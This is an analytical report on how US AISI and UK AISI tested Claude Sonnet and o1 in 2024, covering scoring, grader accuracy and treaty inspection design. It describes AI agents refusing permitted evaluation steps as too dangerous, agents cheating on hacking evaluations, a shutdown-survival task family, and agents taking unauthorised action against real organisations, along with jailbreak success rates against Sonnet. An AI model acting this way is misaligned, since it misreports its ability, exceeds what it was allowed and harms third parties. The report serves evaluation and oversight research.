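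- **Protection outside the model.** The safeguard tests of Sonnet did not cover measures that a company takes elsewhere, such as banning abusive customers.

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill with more time, but the lack of state-level hacking tasks is harder to remedy. US AISI and UK AISI explain in the o1 report that state attackers are so sophisticated and well resourced that automated tests of their skills are inherently difficult to prepare. Yet these may be the abilities that states would most want an agreement to limit.

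UK AISI's scheme for sorting its hacking tasks could help a larger group of states plan their coverage. The scheme is in effect a grid, with nine skills along one side and levels of expertise along the other. Before an inspection, the parties could enter in each square which team would run a test and which would repeat part of it. They would then see any empty squares in time to find tests for them.

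## The common test set-up and scoring

US AISI and UK AISI mostly ran different tests, but they prepared the tests by the same procedure, built their agents to the same basic design and expressed the uncertainty of their scores in the same way.

### Practice, repair and the full run

Both tests followed the procedure outlined earlier for o1. Staff first ran the tests on practice tasks, known as a development set, and checked the results for signs that a technical fault was holding the model back. They repaired the prompts or the virtual computers before the full run. US AISI and UK AISI describe one such round for Sonnet, after which they found and corrected a few more faults in the test tasks. They had to do a second round for o1, and they report the scores from the second full run.

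Faults in the test set-up can make a model look weaker than it is. In the Sonnet test, UK AISI's Python tool suffered from timeouts, and the prompt left out the name of the computer the agent was supposed to attack. UK AISI noticed both faults only after the full run, and fixing them improved Sonnet's performance. In other cases, an ambiguous prompt led the agent to submit the right answer in the wrong format, and staff gave it credit by hand.

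These corrections were reasonable, but making them late risks biasing the scores. Testers tend to look for faults where a score surprises them, so a team that expected a weak model might stop looking once it saw a low score. Testers can also fit their prompts to the tasks in the test, which gives the model a higher score than it would reach on other tasks of the same kind.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls tuning on the tasks that produce the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this work. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. Applied to the 40 Cybench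 challenges, that split would leave 8 to 12 for the final score, too few to compare models with any confidence. Inspectors would do better to copy UK AISI, which tuned its hacking agent on separate challenges in the same format, and keep all the official tasks for the official run.

### The agent loop

Both teams ran their agents in the loop described earlier, in which the software runs the model's commands and returns the results. This design is called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, because the model usually writes out some reasoning before it proposes an action. Each prompt contains the task, a description of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.

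Players in hacking competitions search for hidden text called a flag. UK AISI's prompt could be as short as an address and a question about whether the agent could find the flag there. The agent might begin by listing the files at that address, then use the result to choose its next command. This loop continues until the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit. Scoring is easy because the software only has to compare the submitted text with the flag.

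The agents could type commands into a Linux computer, run Python programs, and create and edit files. For hacking tasks they also had Ghidra, a program from the US National Security Agency that helps turn finished software back into readable code. Another tool let them submit an answer. In Cybench, an agent could keep trying until it submitted the flag or ran out of messages.

The virtual computers protected the testers' own systems, but some had internet access. Agents needed it to install software in US AISI's machine-learning tasks and to browse the web in some of UK AISI's tasks. An agent with internet access may cheat by finding the answers to a public test online. The International Network recommends switching off internet access for tasks that do not need it and scanning the records for cheating.

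US AISI ran Cybench and MLAgentBench on Inspect, a framework that UK AISI had built. Inspect sends the prompts, runs the tools, handles errors and records every step, so another team with the same files can repeat the test without rebuilding the software. UK AISI did not name the framework it used for its own tests, but it was presumably Inspect.

### Limits on attempts and messages

In Cybench, US AISI gave each model ten attempts at every challenge. Each attempt could last up to 100 messages, with one tool use per message, and the software stopped any command that ran on the Linux computer for more than 180 seconds.

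US AISI changed its limits for MLAgentBench between the two exercises. It allowed Sonnet five attempts of 60 messages each, and o1 ten attempts of 100 messages, or two hours of running time for the tools if that ran out first. It tested the reference models again under the new limits, so the comparisons within each report are fair in this respect, but o1's score is not directly comparable with Sonnet's score in the earlier report. UK AISI allowed ten attempts at most of its tasks and three at the GAIA questions. It gave no limit on messages.

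The limit of 100 messages may have lowered o1's success rate more than Sonnet's. US AISI calculated that halving the limit to 50 would have lowered Sonnet's success rate on Cybench by less than 1%, and inferred that raising it above 100 would probably make only a modest difference. But o1 continued to solve new challenges at message counts where the other models had levelled off.

Other testers have since dropped the limit on messages. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe running Cybench on Inspect with ten attempts per challenge. They instead capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the short units of text that a model reads or writes. Several of these researchers work for UK AISI, CAISI or METR. Scores from their version are not comparable with those from 2024, even though the challenges have the same names.

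Inspectors would need to justify whatever limit they chose, and could reasonably base it on what a realistic attacker could afford. The 2024 limits were probably low by that standard, because the institutes spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost.

### Reference models and the effect of tuning

The reference models for the new Sonnet were its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three. When the institutes tested o1, they added the new Sonnet as a reference model. If a new model does no better than one the public has used for months, releasing it is less likely to give attackers something new.

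Testers can skew the comparison by preparing more carefully for one model than for another. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they had optimised their agents particularly for the new and old Sonnet. Suppose two models could each solve 16 of 40 challenges with instructions that suited them. If the testers fitted the instructions to the first model, the second might misread the required format and fail four challenges it could have solved. The first would then score 40% and the second 30%, entirely because of how the testers wrote the instructions.

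The institutes accepted this bias on purpose. They wanted to know whether the new Sonnet was much more capable than existing models at tasks that could do harm, and favouring it made them less likely to miss a large advance. They warned that small differences between models might be arbitrary. The comparison between the two Sonnets is less biased than the others, because both benefited from the tuning.

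In the o1 test, the bias may have run the other way. UK AISI tested its software and reasoning agent on the new Sonnet and GPT-4o, then fixed the errors that stopped tasks from working. Both teams adapted their agents to o1's trouble with tools, but the new Sonnet, now a reference model, may still have had an advantage on UK AISI's tasks.

Agent tuning would become a serious dispute if a treaty banned models "more capable than" a named reference model. A host could claim that the inspectors had made its model look stronger by tuning the agent for it. Spending the same number of hours tuning the agent for each model would answer part of that complaint. A fixed limit, such as a number of tasks solved, would remove the need to compare models.

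### Pass@N and the standard error

For tasks on which success is easy to recognise, the institutes reported Pass@N:

Pass@N = (tasks solved at least once in N attempts) ÷ (all tasks attempted)

A task that the model solves once in ten attempts counts as much as one it solves every time. This scoring suits cases where an attacker can easily retry and will know when an attempt has worked. It is less suitable for attacks on guarded networks, where the first failure might alert the defenders.

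The score also depends heavily on N, the number of attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A treaty limit expressed as a percentage would mean little unless it also stated N.

The standard error shows how far the average might move if the testers had drawn a different sample of tasks:

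Standard error = s ÷ √(n − 1)

Here n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the individual task scores are. When each task is scored 1 or 0 and the model solves a share p of them, s = √(p(1 − p)).

This is the formula in the o1 report. In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they divided by √n instead. The difference seems to be only in wording, because standard deviation is commonly calculated in two ways, and dividing by √n gives the same answer if they used the other way. The errors they published for Sonnet on MLAgentBench fit this explanation.

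The standard error leaves out other sources of uncertainty. US AISI and UK AISI noted that their error bars do not reflect how the results might change with a different agent. A faulty tool or a tight message limit could also lower every score without widening the error bars.

### Comparing o1 and Sonnet on Cybench

o1's 45% on Cybench means that it solved 18 of the 40 challenges at least once in ten attempts. The new Sonnet, which tied for the best reference score of 35%, solved 14. The standard errors are:

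o1: √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39) = 0.080, or 8.0 percentage points

Sonnet: √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 39) = 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points

The error bars therefore run from 37% to 53% for o1 and from 27.4% to 42.6% for Sonnet. They overlap, so a reader might conclude that the test found no real difference.

That would waste some of the evidence. The two models attempted the same challenges, and much of the uncertainty in each score comes from not knowing whether those 40 were unusually easy or hard. An easy set would have raised both scores. Comparing the models challenge by challenge removes most of this shared uncertainty:

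| | Sonnet solved it | Sonnet failed |
|---|---|---|
| **o1 solved it** | 14 | 4 |
| **o1 failed** | 0 | 22 |

The models had the same result on 36 challenges, so only the other four help to separate them, and o1 won all four. If the models were equally good, each of these four would have been as likely to favour Sonnet as o1, and the chance of o1 winning them all would be (½)⁴, or 1 in 16. The usual two-sided test also counts the equal chance of four wins for Sonnet, which doubles this to 2 in 16, a p-value of 0.125.

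Researchers commonly call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. Five challenges in o1's favour and none in Sonnet's would have given 0.063, and six would have given 0.031. If the same pattern had continued over 60 challenges, the expected six differences would have been enough to meet that threshold.

The four are also weaker evidence than they look. Three of them were cryptography puzzles that none of the reference models solved, so they may show strength in cryptography more than in hacking generally. And o1 solved one of the three, noisy-crc, in only one of its ten attempts. If that attempt had failed, the count would have been three to none, with a p-value of 0.25.

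US AISI stated that o1 "strictly outperformed" the reference models, meaning that it solved every challenge that any of them had solved, plus three more. This is true of these 40 challenges but does not establish that o1 would do better on a new set.

An inspector's conclusion would depend on how the treaty defined its limit. Suppose it banned any model that could solve more than half of these 40 challenges. With 18 solved, o1 would be three short of a breach. The standard error would be irrelevant because the treaty would name the challenges instead of sampling them. But given o1's trouble with tools, the inspector could not rule out that a better agent, a longer message limit or more attempts would have produced three more successes. If the treaty had set the limit at 16 challenges, o1's 18 would have shown a breach, provided that the agent had found the flags without cheating.

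A limit on hacking ability in general would be harder to apply. Two standard errors on either side of 45% give a range from about 29% to 61%, so the test could not show whether o1 would solve more or less than half of all challenges of this type. Running each of the 40 challenges another hundred times would hardly help, because the main uncertainty comes from the choice of challenges. The inspectors would need about 160 challenges to halve the standard error.

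NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* has since described a statistical method for this second kind of question. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate how difficult each question is and how accurate a language model would be beyond the questions in the test. NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and reported that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. ExecutiveGov notes that analysts must specify the statistical model correctly, which delegations could dispute in an inspection. Any delegation can check a count of four to none by hand, so a team might use the simple comparison for its official finding and the more complex method to plan how many tasks it needs.

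### Where the two set-ups differed

The shared design left each institute free to choose its tasks, limits and grading:

| Part of the set-up | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | ReAct | ReAct |
| Framework | Inspect, for Cybench and MLAgentBench | Not named |
| Measure of uncertainty | Standard error | Standard error |
| Tasks | Public collections | Public and private tasks |
| Attempts per agent task | Ten, but five on MLAgentBench with Sonnet | Ten on most tasks, three on GAIA |
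| Messages per attempt | 100, but 60 on MLAgentBench with Sonnet | Not given |
| Partly successful work on machine learning | Earns a partial score | Counts as a success or a failure, with the line at 80% |
| Answers to harmful requests | Scored from 1 to 5 for helpfulness | Marked as compliant or not |

Both institutes used a language model to grade harmful answers, but their scoring rules differed. UK AISI's grader marked an answer as compliant if it contained helpful information relevant to the request. US AISI's grader gave 2 points out of 5 to an answer that was mostly unhelpful but included one substantial detail. The same answer could therefore count as a failure of the safeguards under UK AISI's rules and as a fairly good result for them under US AISI's.

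The two institutes also checked their graders differently. For each combination of model, attack and set of requests, UK AISI staff reviewed at least 80 answers that the grader had marked as compliant, or all of them if there were fewer than 80. The staff agreed with the grader more than 90% of the time, and usually more than 95%. US AISI compared its grader's scores with staff scores on 50 answers. The scores matched exactly on 32 answers and were within one point of each other on 47. But US AISI had used the same answers to improve the grader, so the grader would probably agree with staff less often on new ones. US AISI acknowledged that its staff had also scored the answers without written criteria.

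### What to fix in advance

The International Network distinguishes between producing a model's answers and scoring them. It wants scoring criteria and graders to stay the same whenever evaluators compare models. Evaluators may vary prompts and settings to find out what each model can do at its best, since a prompt that does not suit a model reveals little about its abilities.

That division would work well for a multinational team. Before seeing the model, the parties could fix:

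- the exact version of every task and of the software that runs it;
- the number of attempts, and the limit on messages, tokens or time;
- the grader, its written criteria and the number of answers that people will check;
- the calculation that turns the scores into a finding, including what happens when the result is too uncertain to decide;
- the faults that entitle either side to a second run, and who decides whether one has occurred.

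The last of these comes from the o1 test. Inspectors could not be allowed to repeat the full run whenever they disliked a score, and a host could not be allowed to find a fault in every run that went against it. Keeping the results of both runs would let everyone see how much the repairs had changed them.

Researchers call the general practice preregistration. The network describes it as agreeing on the experiments, and even on a draft of the report, before starting work with the model. NIST already runs a voluntary programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that tests all participants' models on the same unseen data and scores them with the same measures (Defense One, 2026). It began with image analysis, so it is more an example of the method than a ready-made test for dangerous abilities.

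The team should settle the prompts, tools and finer details of the agent only after it has worked with the model. If the parties fixed these years ahead, a host could train a model to perform badly with exactly that agent, and the details would soon be out of date. The team should record each change and the reason for it, as the network asks evaluators to do, and stop making changes before the official run.

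Inspectors would also need the full logs, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. In their Cybench example, Dubois and colleagues found unexpectedly low scores. The logs showed that agents had declined to take important steps, describing them as too dangerous. Without the logs, an inspector would have recorded these refusals as inability. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of the refusals, so the researchers had a language model classify whole transcripts and compared its classifications with human ones.

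A host may object that the logs contain secrets. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends a standard format for logs and suggests removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Under an agreement, the host might keep the only full copy, fingerprinted like the weights, and let every national team read it on site.

Much of the official guidance is still voluntary or incomplete. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced that CAISI was seeking comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with findings on how reliably agents perform. The International Network built on the draft, but its own document leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. Those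 subjects made up most of the 2024 exercises, so the parties to an agreement would have to write many of the relevant rules themselves.

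## The two teams' results compared

Both teams found the new Sonnet a modest advance at most on models that the public could already use. They seemed to disagree about o1, which came first in US AISI's hacking tests but not in UK AISI's. Here are the main scores, all from 2024, beside those of the best reference model on the same test:

| Model | Test | Score | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
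| Sonnet | Cybench (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35%, older Sonnet and o1-preview |
| Sonnet | Hacking, non-expert level (UK AISI) | 90% | 82%, older Sonnet |
| Sonnet | Hacking, apprentice level (UK AISI) | 36% | 29%, older Sonnet |
| Sonnet | MLAgentBench (US AISI) | 57% | 46%, older Sonnet |
| Sonnet | Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64%, older Sonnet |
| Sonnet | General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35%, GPT-4o |
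| o1 | Cybench (US AISI) | 45% | 35%, new Sonnet and o1-preview |
| o1 | Hacking, non-expert level (UK AISI) | 79% | 90%, new Sonnet |
| o1 | Hacking, apprentice level (UK AISI) | 46% or 36% | 46%, new Sonnet |
| o1 | MLAgentBench (US AISI) | 48% | 49%, new Sonnet and o1-preview |
| o1 | Software engineering (UK AISI) | 50% | 67%, new Sonnet |
| o1 | General reasoning (UK AISI) | 57% | 58%, o1-preview |

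The hacking scores are Pass@10, and the other scores are averages over all attempts.

### Sonnet's hacking scores

US AISI found that the new Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 Cybench challenges, while the older Sonnet and o1-preview solved 14 each. UK AISI found that the new Sonnet solved 5 of the 14 apprentice-level tasks, while the older Sonnet solved 4. Apprentice-level tasks suit someone with one to three years of professional experience in security.

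The two results rank the models in opposite order, but each gap is a single task. US AISI's ranking also depended on the measure. The new Sonnet solved one fewer Cybench challenge than o1-preview but succeeded in a slightly higher share of all its attempts, 26.5% compared with 25.8%. US AISI described both differences as smaller than the measurement error.

UK AISI did find one wider gap, on 17 easier tasks that involved exploiting a software weakness. The new Sonnet scored 82% and the older one 59%, a difference of four tasks. UK AISI also named four tasks that the new Sonnet solved and both the older Sonnet and GPT-4o failed. This was the best evidence of progress in the hacking tests, but it did not hold up, because the older Sonnet solved at least three of those four tasks in the o1 exercise a month later.

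The most informative part of UK AISI's work on Sonnet may have been its unscored follow-up on three tasks that the model had failed. Staff found that the model was often a long way from succeeding. On one task, it found every device on a network and drew up a correct plan, but could not carry out the plan even with a person helping. On another, it failed to write a working attack after staff had given it the right strategy and the outline of the code. A result of no successes in ten attempts does not show how close the model came, which inspectors would want to know if a model scored just below a limit.

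UK AISI also checked whether Sonnet's training data might have included the answers to public tasks. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks, as one would expect if the answers had leaked. But the two sets of tasks were small and differed in other ways, so UK AISI concluded only that leaked answers probably did not explain its overall findings. US AISI used only public challenges, so it could not have made this comparison alone.

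### Why o1 led in only one set of hacking tests

The simplest explanation is that the two teams tested different skills. Without the three cryptography puzzles that only o1 solved, its lead over the new Sonnet on Cybench would have been 15 to 14. Cryptography accounts for 15 of Cybench's 40 challenges, while UK AISI's list of nine hacking skills has no separate entry for it. A few of UK AISI's tasks do involve cryptography, but among its tasks on finding and exploiting weaknesses, o1 solved none that had defeated every reference model.

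Chance and the design of the agents may also have contributed. UK AISI's gap at the non-expert level, 79% against 90%, would be a difference of three tasks (23 against 26) if there were still 29 tasks. In each skill area UK AISI compared, o1 scored within the margin of error of the best reference models. Each team also built its own agent, so o1's trouble with tools may have lowered its success rate more in UK AISI's tests than in US AISI's.

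So both teams could be right, because o1 was better than the other models at some cryptography puzzles and about as good at the rest of the work. Someone who saw only US AISI's scores might have thought o1 was a better hacker in general, and someone who saw only UK AISI's would probably have missed its new strength.

Readers learned more from the two teams' results than from either team's alone because the teams ran different sets of tests. A single team that ran both sets would have learned the same. A second team adds something that one team can't when it repeats the first team's measurements. Chemical weapons inspectors get this repetition by having at least two laboratories analyse their samples.

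### An impossible percentage

The US AISI and UK AISI report gives two different scores for o1 on the apprentice-level hacking tasks. The summary that opens the hacking chapter puts o1 at 46%, level with the new Sonnet, but UK AISI's own results a few pages later put it at 36% on 13 tasks, ten points behind the new Sonnet.

The lower score, 36%, cannot be right if there were 13 tasks, because four successes would be 31% and five would be 38%. The figure may be left over from the earlier report, in which the new Sonnet solved 5 of 14 tasks, or 36%. Someone may also have copied the wrong line, since UK AISI gives o1 the same two scores, 79% and 36%, for finding weaknesses alone and for hacking overall.

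That makes 46% more plausible but does not prove it, since the figure could be a copy of Sonnet's score. The public mostly saw 36%, which NIST used in its summary of the test, last updated in February 2025. Anyone who read only the summary would have concluded that o1 was clearly behind.

The reports contain other figures that do not add up:

- US AISI's best reference score for Sonnet on MLAgentBench is 48% in the summary and 46% in the table of results. The scores for the individual tasks average 46%.
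- In the same table, GPT-4o's total is 22.5%, but its task scores average 34%.
- UK AISI wrote in both reports that 13 of its tasks on operating systems overlapped with its "12 Network Operations tasks". Thirteen tasks cannot overlap with twelve, and elsewhere in the Sonnet report UK AISI counts 22 network tasks.
- UK AISI reports that a jailbreak worked within five attempts on 85.3% of its private queries about crime and self-harm. There were 46 queries, and 39 successes would be 84.8%. UK AISI may have averaged the scores of three categories of query, which could produce 85.3%, but it does not explain this.

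None of these slips changes a main conclusion of the 2024 tests, but a government accused of breaking an agreement would look for mistakes like these. Inspectors could prevent most of them by reporting counts beside percentages. "Six of 13" is hard to confuse with "five of 14", and any reader can use the counts to check the percentage.

### Software and AI development

The teams' results on AI development look contradictory at first. The new Sonnet scored 57% on MLAgentBench in US AISI's tests but 5% on machine learning in UK AISI's.

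Most of this difference could come from the scoring and the choice of tasks. US AISI gave partial credit on a scale from 0%, the performance of the unimproved AI model, to 100%, the best result a person had achieved. UK AISI counted any score below 80% as a failure. By that standard, the new Sonnet's average score would have been a pass on only one of US AISI's nine tasks. UK AISI also had only three machine-learning tasks, one of which took a human expert about six hours.

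The two teams' results show that the model could often improve a machine-learning system but seldom matched a very good human solution, and neither score alone shows both. A treaty that limited "success at AI development" would therefore have to specify whether partial success counted.

The new Sonnet's lead over the older one on MLAgentBench was also uncertain. It averaged 11 points higher, but with only nine tasks the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, and US AISI found no statistically significant improvement. UK AISI's software tests showed a lead of only two points, although the new Sonnet did clearly better at general reasoning. UK AISI's staff also read the new Sonnet's attempts to remove duplicates from a very large collection of sentences. They noticed that the model tried a wider range of solutions than the others, but that it did not test its programs on a small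 part of the data first.

In both teams' results, o1 was on average no better than the best reference models, but it did best when the testers counted its most successful attempt out of ten. On MLAgentBench, its best attempts averaged 81%, compared with 78% for o1-preview and 73% for the new Sonnet. On UK AISI's shorter tasks, o1 succeeded in 55% of attempts, less than o1-preview or the new Sonnet, but solved 84% of the tasks at least once, slightly more than either.

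The leads are too small to prove much, but they are consistent with a model that has an intermittent fault. If o1 sometimes failed because it formatted a command wrongly, a few more attempts would get it past the problem. Two teams with different tasks and agents found the same pattern, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one test.

The faulty-tools tasks, on which o1 did badly, also lowered its software score. UK AISI listed them under general reasoning when it described its tests, but its published averages are correct only if the tasks count as software engineering. Moving them to general reasoning would raise o1's software score from 50% to 54% and lower the new Sonnet's from 67% to 66%, narrowing the gap between the two models from 17 points to 12.

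### Biology with and without tools

Only US AISI published results on biology, so readers could not compare them with results from the UK team. US AISI did have a useful human baseline, because LAB-Bench reports how experts with doctorates answered the same questions.

The experts could skip questions, but US AISI made the models answer every one. To make the comparison fairer, US AISI gave the experts the score expected from a random guess on each question they skipped, such as a quarter of a mark when there were four possible answers.

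The experts had also used software for two of the five sets of questions, one on DNA and protein sequences and one on planning gene cloning. US AISI therefore gave the models a Python tool with standard biology software for those two sets, then repeated the test without the tool.

| Questions | New Sonnet compared with experts | o1 compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences, with tools | Slightly better | Somewhat worse |
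| Planning the cloning of genes, with tools | Worse | Worse, but level when it took the most common of 20 answers |
| Laboratory protocols | Worse | Worse |
| Figures in research papers | Worse | Worse |
| Tables in research papers | About equal | About equal |

Tools raised the new Sonnet's score on the sequence questions from well below the experts' to slightly above it. This is unsurprising, since the questions involve long strings of letters that a program can search and count more reliably than a language model can. US AISI argued that results with tools are more realistic because people who use a model for this work usually have similar software. Inspectors who tested only the model without tools could seriously underestimate what it could help someone do.

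US AISI saw no clear benefit from tools on the 33 cloning questions. With so few questions, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 9 points, so US AISI could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The same score on the 600 sequence questions would have a standard error of only about 2 points.

In its o1 tests, US AISI also checked whether the multiple-choice format was helping the models. It took 200 of the sequence questions, removed the answer choices and asked the models to write their own answers. o1 and most of the others did worse, so they had probably used the choices to rule out wrong answers or correct their own. But many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as a length of 380 when the correct length was 379. A marker testing whether o1 understood the method, rather than whether it got the exact length, might not count that as an error.

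US AISI and UK AISI wrote that, without better tests and laboratory studies with people, US AISI remained uncertain how o1's abilities in biology would translate into real risks. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was more alarmed by the Sonnet results. It argued that the model's skill with sequences could help people engineer harmful organisms, and that such results would lead to a recall in any other industry. It also wanted Congress to give US AISI formal authority. The group was right that the combination of biological skill and weak safeguards deserved attention, but it gave little weight to the question sets on which Sonnet still did worse than the experts. A multiple-choice test of sequence analysis also falls far short of showing that a novice could make a pathogen.

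### One jailbreak, two ways of scoring

The two teams came closest to repeating an experiment when both tried the same jailbreak on the new Sonnet. UK AISI had developed it against the older model, and neither team adapted it to the new one.

UK AISI found that, with the jailbreak, the new Sonnet complied with 77.8% of the HarmBench requests at the first attempt and 97.8% when given five attempts per request. The jailbreak did not seem to make the model less capable, since its score on a set of harmless but difficult science questions fell only slightly, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

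When US AISI's testers asked for something harmful without using a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the lowest score. With each of the four jailbreaks they tried, including the shared one, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5. A score of 4 required an accurate and comprehensive answer with concrete examples.

The two teams' results are consistent. UK AISI's 77.8% includes any answer with some helpful and relevant information, so it should be higher than the share of answers that US AISI considered comprehensive. UK AISI's result shows that the safeguards usually failed, but not how much help the model then gave. US AISI's scores show that the model often gave a lot. Because two teams using separately built graders found the same weakness, Anthropic would have had difficulty blaming the result on one team's scoring.

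Neither team established whether the answers were correct. UK AISI did not score accuracy for these requests. US AISI's grader was supposed to consider it, but had no list of correct answers to check against. A confident answer with a fatal mistake could have scored well.

UK AISI's other tests show how hard it is to tell whether one model's safeguards are better than another's. The shared jailbreak worked on the older Sonnet 98.7% of the time, so the new model seemed more resistant. A second attack had the opposite result, succeeding on the first attempt 25% of the time on the older model and 35.7% on the new one. A third succeeded within 20 attempts on 19% of requests to the new model, compared with 53% for the older one. UK AISI warned that an attack developed against the older Sonnet might work less well on the new one because the models differ, even if the new one is no better protected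 overall.

An attack aimed at agents raised the new Sonnet's compliance with a set of harmful agent tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both teams noted that earlier research had found other companies' models vulnerable too.

### How accurate the graders were

The safeguard results are only as reliable as the language models that graded the answers. At first sight, UK AISI's grader was much better. Its agreement with staff was above 90%, while US AISI's grader had exact matches in only 32 of 50 cases.

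But the graders had different jobs, and it is easier to agree on whether an answer is compliant than on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. US AISI published all 50 pairs of scores, which makes a fairer comparison possible. A 2 requires at least one useful detail, so any score of 2 or more can be treated as compliant. On that basis, US AISI's grader rated 41 answers compliant, and the staff had rated 38 of those (93%) compliant too, about the same as UK AISI's figure.

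US AISI's grader also tended to score answers higher than its staff did, giving the higher score in 14 of the 18 cases where they differed. Of the 25 answers the grader scored 4 or 5, the staff had scored only 21 that highly. The true share of comprehensive answers may therefore be somewhat below US AISI's figure, and the safeguards slightly less weak than they appeared. This can't be confirmed from the 50 answers, because US AISI chose them to cover a range of scores.

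UK AISI's check had a different weakness. Its staff reviewed only answers the grader had marked as compliant, so they could find harmless answers it had wrongly counted but not harmful ones it had missed. Inspectors should have people review a random sample of the answers marked as compliant and another of the rest.

The shared jailbreak on the new Sonnet was also the one case in which UK AISI did not report agreement above 95%. If the grader was wrong about a tenth of the answers it marked as compliant, the first-attempt figure of 77.8% would fall to about 70%, still a serious failure.

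Such mistakes matter more when testers make several attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly marks one refusal in ten as compliant. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one wrong mark is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so a model that always refused would appear to comply with about 41% of the requests. UK AISI recognised this problem and had its staff read at least one answer marked compliant for every request the model seemed to have failed.

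The teams could have learned more from the shared jailbreak with little extra effort by exchanging the answers they had collected and running both graders on the full set. Any remaining difference between the scores would then have come from the graders rather than from the particular answers each team happened to get. A multinational team could do this routinely, because regrading an answer requires no further access to the model.

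### The same models a month later

Since the institutes used the new Sonnet as a reference model for o1, both reports contain scores for it. Some of them moved a good deal:

| Test of the new Sonnet | Sonnet report | o1 report |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 32.5% | 35% |
| MLAgentBench | 57% | 49% |
| UK AISI hacking, non-expert level | 90% | 90% |
| UK AISI hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 46% |
| UK AISI software engineering | 66% | 67% |

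Several things had changed between the two exercises:

- Both teams had altered their agents for o1, and US AISI used the altered agent on Cybench.
- On MLAgentBench, US AISI had changed its limits, including a new cap of two hours of tool time per attempt, and left out the house-price result. It had also changed how agents submitted their work, so that they could submit a solution and then carry on improving it.
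- UK AISI had 13 apprentice-level tasks instead of 14, and had enlarged its software and reasoning tests.
- The institutes identified the new Sonnet by its name on Amazon's Bedrock service, where they had previously given its name on Anthropic's own. They may have reached it by a different route.

The Cybench tasks and stated limits were the same both times, so the results give some idea of how much scores vary when little has changed. No model's score moved by more than one challenge. The new Sonnet gained one and the older Sonnet lost one, which was enough to reverse their ranking, so no important decision should depend on it.

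The apprentice-level hacking score rose ten points, from 36% (5 of 14 tasks) to 46% (6 of 13). Dropping a task that the model had failed would raise the score to 38%, and one more success would account for the rest.

The fall in MLAgentBench scores was probably real, and the set-up probably caused it. The older Sonnet's score dropped even further than the new one's, from 46% to 30%. More than a third of that drop came from one task, making a language model run faster, on which its score fell from 47% to 3%. Without that task and the house-price task, the new Sonnet, the older Sonnet and GPT-4o each lost between 8 and 10 points. Three models from two companies are unlikely to have all got worse by a similar amount within weeks.

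The new cap on tool time could plausibly explain the fall. In the first exercise, an attempt could use up to ten hours of tool time. The average was 73 minutes for the new Sonnet and 89 for the older one, so some attempts had probably taken more than two hours. Under the new cap, an agent that trained a slow but accurate model might have run out of time. The institutes do not discuss the fall, and only a further test that changed one setting at a time could confirm the cause.

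A score can also stay steady while the results behind it change. The new Sonnet's software score rose only from 66% to 67%, but on the six task families that UK AISI used both times, it rose from 66% to 75%. UK AISI had added a difficult seventh family, about surviving a shutdown, and the model's 21% there lowered the average.

If an agreement had banned models that scored more than 50% on MLAgentBench, the new Sonnet would have been over the limit in the first exercise but not in the second, although there is no sign that the model had changed. The parties could guard against this by keeping one older model as a permanent control and retesting it at every inspection. If the control's score moved, the inspectors would know that their set-up had changed, and would have to find the cause before they judged the new model. This only works if some state or company keeps the old model available,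 because developers eventually withdraw their products.

### How far AI has moved since

The models in these tests fell behind quickly. OpenAI's o1 ranked first of 86 models when it came out and has since dropped to 117th of 240, according to *o1*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the average success rate of AI models on apprentice-level hacking tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

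In 2024, the new Sonnet and o1 both failed every apprentice-level task in UK AISI's category for planning and carrying out attacks. By 2026, UK AISI was using much harder tests. In addition to short challenges with hidden flags, it ran simulations of whole attacks, which require a model to complete a long series of steps. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's list of its publications, reports a significant improvement on these simulations by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one.

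UK AISI also found that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had become faster. At that rate, an agreement that set its limit by naming particular challenges would soon be out of date. UK AISI judged two models that anyone can download to be about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier.

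Some newer findings cast doubt on the old methods as well as the scores. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limits on computing power changed both agents' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress, which makes the tight limits of 2024 look more questionable. In July 2026, it reported cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so inspectors can no longer assume that an agent that submits the right flag has solved the challenge as intended.

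Testing has also become more dangerous. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation in 2026. It later examined why Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, pursued an attack through the software supply chain, and tightened the security of its tests. A multinational team would need rules for such accidents, including rules on who could stop a test and which government would have to warn the victims.

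## What was published and what was withheld

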